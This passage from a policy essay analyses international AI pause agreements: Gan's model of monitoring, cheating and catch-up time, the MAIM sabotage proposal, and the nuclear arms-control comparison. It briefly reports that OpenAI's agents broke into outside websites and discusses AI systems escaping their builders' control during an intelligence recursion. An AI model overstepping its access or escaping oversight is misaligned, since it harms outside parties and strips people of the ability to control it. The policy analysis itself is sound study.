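Gan's model shows how several of these differences affect enforcement. In it, two countries pause work on more capable AI but continue safety research. One country starts six months behind the other, and either might secretly resume the paused work.

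If the leader stops, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. In Gan's main example, the follower makes 81 per cent of its early progress by learning from the leader. This learning closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the gap narrows, and the follower has to finish with its own slower research. In a simpler version where research speed is constant, the catch-up time equals the original lead multiplied by (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*, where *u* is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research. If *u* is 3.9, the multiplier is about 2.

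The 12 months shrink during the pause because both countries keep adding chips, even though AI gets no more capable. A follower that starts cheating later has more computing power for its secret project, so the leader has less time to discover the project and restart its own.

Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive without costing more than the pause is worth. Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time. The limits then follow in four steps:

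1. A cheat gets 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and restarts, and 3.2 otherwise. Cheating is worth no more than an honest pause if the chance of escape is at most (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 68 per cent.
2. If monitors would detect cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they miss it for *w* months is e⁻ᵐʷ. To keep this at or below 68 per cent, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. This is the lower bound, set by deterrence.
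3. A pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and monitoring costs each of them 27 × *m*. Neither will pay for an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. This is the upper bound, set by willingness to pay.
4. The lower bound stays below the upper one only if *w* is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Most either country will pay for (*m*) | Can the pause hold? |
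|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.056 | No |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for monitoring.

If monitoring cost half as much, each country would pay for twice as much of it, and the shortest workable window would drop to 3.45 months. The pause could then hold until month 31.8, when the time left before Gan's pause is due to end at month 36 equals the time a cheating follower would need to catch up. Beyond that date, the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it, and this version of the model no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of nearly 14 months and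 could not start the pause.

A follower with as much computing power as the leader is harder to deter. It does its own research at full strength, so it does not slow down when the leader stops providing ideas. It can also repeat the leader's last six months of work with more chips than the leader had at the time. It therefore catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At Gan's original cost, the two countries could not sustain a pause even at the start, but at half that cost they could.

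This gives the United States a reason to keep restricting China's chips while it negotiates, although those restrictions are one of Beijing's main grievances. Protecting research secrets might gain more time than restricting chips. In Gan's calculations, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends it only to 13.3.

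The dates are illustrative. Gan took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario and chose the values of survival and control without evidence. The model leaves out false alarms and the security cost of transparency. It also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it, although in the same example the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

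Deterrence is also weak in this model. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of success. Reducing that to 5 per cent at the start of the pause would require an *m* of about 0.25, more than four times what either country would pay for.

A pause becomes harder to protect as computing power grows, and this result is more durable than the specific dates. Plan A's pause would last five years, well beyond any of them. A treaty that also stopped the growth in AI chips would remove this pressure, though its parties would give up more to keep it.

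### A danger to the country that builds it

An advanced AI system might escape its builder's control, whereas a warhead cannot act against its owner, although it can explode by accident and a false alarm can start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja think loss of control is most likely during an intelligence recursion, when AI systems would design their successors with little human oversight. They say even the builder's allies would have reason to worry. OpenAI's agents have already broken into outside websites, although those agents were far less capable than a superintelligence would be.

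If rival governments believed they might lose control of an advanced AI system, they would have a stronger common interest than the superpowers had. A Soviet leader could hope to gain from an arms race, but a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to argue, partly for this reason, that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*.

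The strength of this common interest depends on how likely each government thinks a catastrophe is. In Gan's example, a country that cheats successfully gains 5 if it avoids a catastrophe and loses 0.8 to development either way. With a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, cheating is worth (0.8 × 5) − 0.8 = 3.2. At 34 per cent it would be worth 2.5, the same as an honest pause, so neither country would gain by cheating even without inspectors.

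If one government thinks there is no danger, the same formulas give a value of 2.8 for a pause, 2.2 for a race and 4.2 for successful cheating. That government has so little to gain from the pause that it would accept very little monitoring, and the agreement would need a window of about 54 months. The follower's window starts at 12 months. One sceptical government is therefore enough to prevent the agreement, however worried the other is.

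Fear of AI can also make enforcement less credible. The United States could answer Soviet cheating by building more missiles, with little risk that its own missiles would destroy it, but a country that answers cheating on AI by restarting its own programme adds to the danger it fears. When Gan uses the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than join the race. After 6.1 months, safety research has lowered the risk enough to make the leader's threat to race credible, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

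### Sabotage as a substitute for mutual vulnerability

The superpowers could accept limits on nuclear weapons partly because neither could disarm the other. A country with the only superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, so they could not rely on retaliating later. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed that countries threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce superintelligence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls it probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger that a race to build superintelligence leads to war.

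The threats might escalate from secretly degrading a rival's training runs to openly attacking its computers and finally bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think such attacks are feasible because data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. They want governments to discuss which activities would provoke an attack, starting with an intelligence recursion, and to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that they alarm rivals. The ABM Treaty similarly kept each side vulnerable to the other's missiles, but it was legally binding.

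MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because a state attacks before its rival has the feared capability. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM therefore needs no secure retaliatory force, and that a victim can be deterred without knowing who attacked it. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, though Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons.

MAIM also requires each country to know what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. A government might strike too early on bad intelligence or miss a sudden advance. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would carry these risks and MAIM would reduce them through warnings and inspections.

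In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis criticises the red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor. He also warns that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years in most projections, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. They point out that nobody has tested how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

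A harder problem is that sabotage may do too little harm to deter a country from pursuing an AI project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that the country loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it may as well try. Suppose that success is worth 100 to a government, sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project, and a wrecked project leaves the government 10 worse off than never starting. Trying is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10, or 1, which is slightly better than the 0 it gets by giving up. Nuclear retaliation deters because the loss would be far greater than 10.

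Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help without stopping every project, because the threat of sabotage would make the most dangerous methods less attractive and force a determined rival to spend money on protection. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but the name "mutual assured" implies more than that.

Stronger security could make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Leaving security weak would avoid this, but it would also make models easier to steal.

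Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a temporary arrangement that would give governments a reason to accept inspections and, eventually, enforceable agreements. Fear of retaliation helped produce SALT, but the superpowers did not have to bomb each other's missile factories to maintain it. A strike on a Chinese or American data centre could start the war that MAIM is meant to prevent.

### The argument over the nuclear comparison

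Some experts reject nuclear arms control as a guide to AI, including Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, who wrote the 2023 article "The Nuclear Governance Model Won't Work for AI". As Eoin McNamara summarises the objection, officials facing something unfamiliar turn to a historical case and neglect the new rules that AI needs. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons may also distract from AI's everyday harms.

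The Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* finds nuclear strategy worth studying but doubts that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence. American satellites could find a missile silo still under construction, but a sudden advance in AI may give no such warning.

Eoin McNamara defends a limited use of the comparison. He thinks reciprocity and strategic stability could help rivals agree to avoid especially unsafe practices, and that governments could stigmatise some uses of AI as they have stigmatised the use of nuclear weapons. He also recommends a Cold War approach called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, in which one side makes a small concession and continues if the other responds in kind. The American and Soviet pledges of 1991 worked similarly.

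Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, call nuclear policy a satisfactory template for controlling military AI. They choose it because the stakes are comparable and because no other field has such a long record of verified agreements between hostile powers. They also say that arms control has demonstrably made war less likely, but the Cold War evidence cannot establish that.

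Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control because no test can yet show in advance, to the satisfaction of most experts, whether an AI model will cause harm. INF inspectors, by contrast, could distinguish two missiles by measuring neutrons, and experts on both sides accepted the result. For now, Fujimoto and Benz recommend confidence-building measures, in which governments share information about their military AI without agreeing to any limits.
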